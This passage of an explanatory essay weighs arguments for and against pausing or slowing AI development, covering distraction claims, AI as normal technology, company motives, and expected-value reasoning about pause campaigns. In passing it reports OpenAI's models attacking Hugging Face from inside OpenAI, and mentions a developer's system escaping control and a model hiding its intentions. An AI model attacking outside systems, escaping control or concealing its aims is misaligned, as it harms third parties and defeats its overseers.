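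Gebru and colleagues worried that describing an AI system as a being that might escape can draw attention away from the responsibility of the company that built it. They wanted laws that make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted gig workers, artists and others whom AI already affects to have a say. They also rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run", since AI development could slow down and still be heading in the wrong direction.

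A pause on training would do little for these people. Some present harms might even grow if companies used all their chips to serve customers, as in AI Futures Project's stopgap. But supporters of a pause could reply that they never meant it to remedy these harms. The dispute is then about whether demanding a pause makes other remedies harder to get.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The first group became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

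The effect on participants' views of immediate harms was less consistent. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Its participants considered immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

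These results count against the idea that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. But participants can give both dangers the highest rating, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

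There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from current harms, and it is mixed. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. But President Biden's executive order a few days earlier also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Nobody knows what the governments and foundations would have done if people had talked less about extinction.

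In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) checked each step of the distraction argument for evidence of cause and effect. One step holds that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful and so attracts investment. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on present problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral. Still, critics who say that one concern crowds out another need to provide evidence.

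*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the opposite view. Events in 2026 offer some support for it, since people angry about data centres or afraid for their jobs added to the pressure for restraint. Some laws also serve both camps. Requiring companies to report incidents, for example, helps people harmed by chatbots today and people worried about a loss of control later. It also places responsibility on the companies, as Gebru and colleagues wanted.

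Two of the statement's signatories also questioned what a pause would stop. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Lawmakers can avoid the term by regulating measurable inputs, as California's SB 27 would, but Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs suggests that Mitchell identified a real problem.

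### Is capability the wrong thing to slow down?

Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. Productivity rose only after they redesigned their factories around production lines and retrained their workers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to argue that AI will also take decades to transform the economy.

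Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it, each of which has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours to teach itself chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because mistakes on a road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from its use, so the speed at which methods improve is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". If so, institutions already get time to adapt, and a pause would slow the wrong stage.

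Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions can make people less safe. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if the restrictions fail. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so email filters and browser warnings protect people better than limits on the model. They call their alternative resilience, which means preparing society to prevent what harm it can and limit the damage from the rest.

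Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In their view, people who rely mainly on slowing capabilities make the same mistake as AI executives, ignoring everything that stands between a capable model and a changed society. But they accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", provided preserving the status quo does not become the goal.

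Slow adoption protects people only when somebody has to adopt the technology before it can do harm. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, before any bank or hospital had installed them. AI companies are also the first to adopt their own models, and they do so quickly. Anthropic took six months to let Claude lead about a quarter of its research, while factories took decades to make a comparable change.

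In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's unforeseen dangers justify unusually strong government powers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. But they think governments can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, because freely downloadable models follow closely behind the best ones.

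That is a better argument against secrecy than against a pause. Secrecy is meant to preserve the leading company's advantage, whereas a pause holds back the leader and also slows rivals who copy its models, so attackers wait longer for their next tool. Hospitals, schools and power companies could use the time to repair their systems if someone paid for the work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected these repairs, partly because they need cooperation between many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies looks easier.

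They say governments should need an especially good reason for a measure that restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A legislated cap on capability research would restrict people before harm has occurred. It would also burden people who are not responsible if the danger came from criminals misusing a model, but not if the developer's own system escaped control. The third condition would not apply to a cap passed in the usual way.

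### Who benefits from a slowdown?

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but he complains that everything Amodei proposed in September also benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise its proposals if they get in its way. Competitors would have to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has, and Amodei prepared to take the company public despite his worries.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, their pay will probably come from funders who have also invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of that, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

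EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, lists other ways the leading companies could gain from a slowdown. A voluntary slowdown might put off stricter laws, such as the ban proposed by Senator Sanders. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese rivals. Companies could focus on profits for a while, or use safety to explain why their models had stopped improving. The last suggestion doesn't fit the evidence well, because the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help doubled between March and October.

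In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023), Spinellis complained that the open letter calling for a pause mainly targeted OpenAI and gave other companies, including some of the signatories' employers, time to catch up. Almost any slowdown benefits some company. A pause that stops only the leader helps its competitors, and one that keeps companies in their current order helps the leader. The fact that a company would benefit is therefore little evidence about whether a slowdown is a good idea.

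Whether a delay lowers risk depends on how much researchers learn in each month of waiting, and a company's motives do not change that. Motives do help to predict how the company will draft the rules and what it will do when nobody is checking. Three kinds of evidence can help to separate a concern for safety from a search for advantage:

- **Support for rules that hurt the company more than its rivals.** By Anthropic's own estimate, the lower threshold it recommends for regulating models would affect it more than most other companies.
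- **Acceptance of a regulator it cannot dismiss.** The law Amodei outlined in November would give the government power over Anthropic's own training runs. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would have asked for weaker terms.
- **Promises kept when they become expensive.** In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its 2023 promise to pause if its models outgrew its safety measures, which supports Karpf's suspicion.

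Karpf's argument is mainly about who should control the pace of AI development. He thinks outside monitoring fails without government enforcement, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could police AI companies much more aggressively. Supporters of a slowdown can agree with this, since companies would have little reason to trust a slowdown that nobody enforced.

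### What is an unlikely pause worth?

Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety reject a pause mainly because they expect it never to happen. Someone who campaigns for one for a year could have spent that time on technical research or a more modest law. Belrose fears that a pause would stall research, but this is a separate objection because it applies only if the campaign succeeds.

Carlsmith answers that even if success is unlikely, the decision depends on how much the extra effort changes the chance of success, how valuable success would be, and what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. For example, suppose a foundation can pay for one of three projects. The numbers are invented, and "points" means percentage points of catastrophic risk.

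| Project | Chance of success without the money | Chance with the money | Risk removed by success | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a pause | 4% | 5% | 15 points | 0.15 points |
| Campaign for mandatory audits | 50% | 55% | 2 points | 0.10 points |
| Research on a safety method | 20% | 24% | 3 points | 0.12 points |

The last column is the change in the chance of success multiplied by the risk that success would remove. The pause campaign is the best choice here, even though it has a 95% chance of failing.

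Small changes to these estimates can reverse the order. If the money raised the chance of a pause by only half a point, the campaign would be worth 0.075 points and come last. It would also come last if it carried a 2 percent chance of a backlash that added three points of risk, which would cut its value to 0.09 points.

The projects also depend on each other. The figure of 15 points assumes that researchers use the pause well. If they all left research to campaign, and the pause therefore removed only five points of risk, the campaign would be worth 0.05. More money for campaigning therefore makes sense only while enough people continue the research that a pause is supposed to help. Some resources are also hard to transfer, since a mathematician, for example, may be a poor lobbyist. Political goodwill is easier to waste, because a legislator may be willing to fight for only one AI bill a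 year.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier trips, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. If the pause campaign's effect could be ten times larger or smaller than assumed, its value could be anywhere from 0.015 to 1.5 points, and the ranking means very little. They prefer policies that would help no matter which view of AI turns out to be right, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

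Some preparations for a slowdown would be useful even if no pause ever came. Verified figures on computing power, for instance, would help an auditor. Carlsmith particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. Supporters of modest rules give up much less for such preparations than for a campaign for an immediate halt.

Carlsmith also thinks people put too much weight on present politics when they judge what is possible. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. This shows what governments can do once they are convinced of a threat, but convincing them is the hard part. One of Carlsmith's biggest worries about strategies that centre on restraint is the low chance of an international agreement.

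### Could technical research be the distraction?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue the opposite, that technical alignment research takes talent away from winning a halt. In 2024 their institute reported their view that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability" and should enhance human intelligence first. If today's researchers cannot succeed, a halt is the only thing that could help. In the example, safety research would then be worth nothing, and a halt would be worth far more than 15 points.

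Carlsmith agrees that someone who is highly confident that humanity can survive only through an international ban lasting several decades should concentrate on getting one. But he sees no basis for that confidence. He thinks it quite possible that technical work will make the difference, with or without a slowdown, and considers betting everything on a ban a serious mistake.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right and technical research is useless. The research project in the table would then be worth 0.024 points instead of 0.12. That might justify moving many researchers to other work, but probably not all of them, because the last few left in the field could each achieve a lot.

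Technical work can also help bring about a halt. Researchers who catch a model hiding its intentions give legislators a much better reason to act than a theoretical argument does. And if a ban ends sooner than its supporters hope, people will urgently need whatever safety methods exist by then. Carlsmith thinks a ban could hold for at least a few years but doubts it would last for decades. He notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, so Yudkowsky's position may be less absolute than the 2024 statement suggests.

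### Would a successful slowdown answer the critics?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to slow down, inspectors could verify it, and the agreement held. Nobody could then call the campaign for a slowdown hopeless, though its downsides might still have outweighed its benefits. Karpf would have the enforcement he asks for, but he could still object if AI companies had written the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares would have evidence that governments can restrain AI, but this wouldn't show that researchers should stop working on alignment.

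A successful slowdown would not provide the evidence needed to settle two other disputes. The first is whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other concerns, which researchers could test by comparing grants and legislative hearings before and after a surge in publicity. The second is whether to treat AI as a normal technology. The case for doing so would weaken if more systems caused serious damage before anyone outside the company that built them used them, and strengthen if slow adoption kept preventing such damage.

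The remaining disagreement is about priorities. Someone can accept every forecast about superintelligence and still think governments owe more to the workers whom AI companies exploit today than to people who might die in a future catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. More incidents might make the belief in catastrophic risk less controversial, but people would still have to decide how much freedom to give up to reduce that risk.
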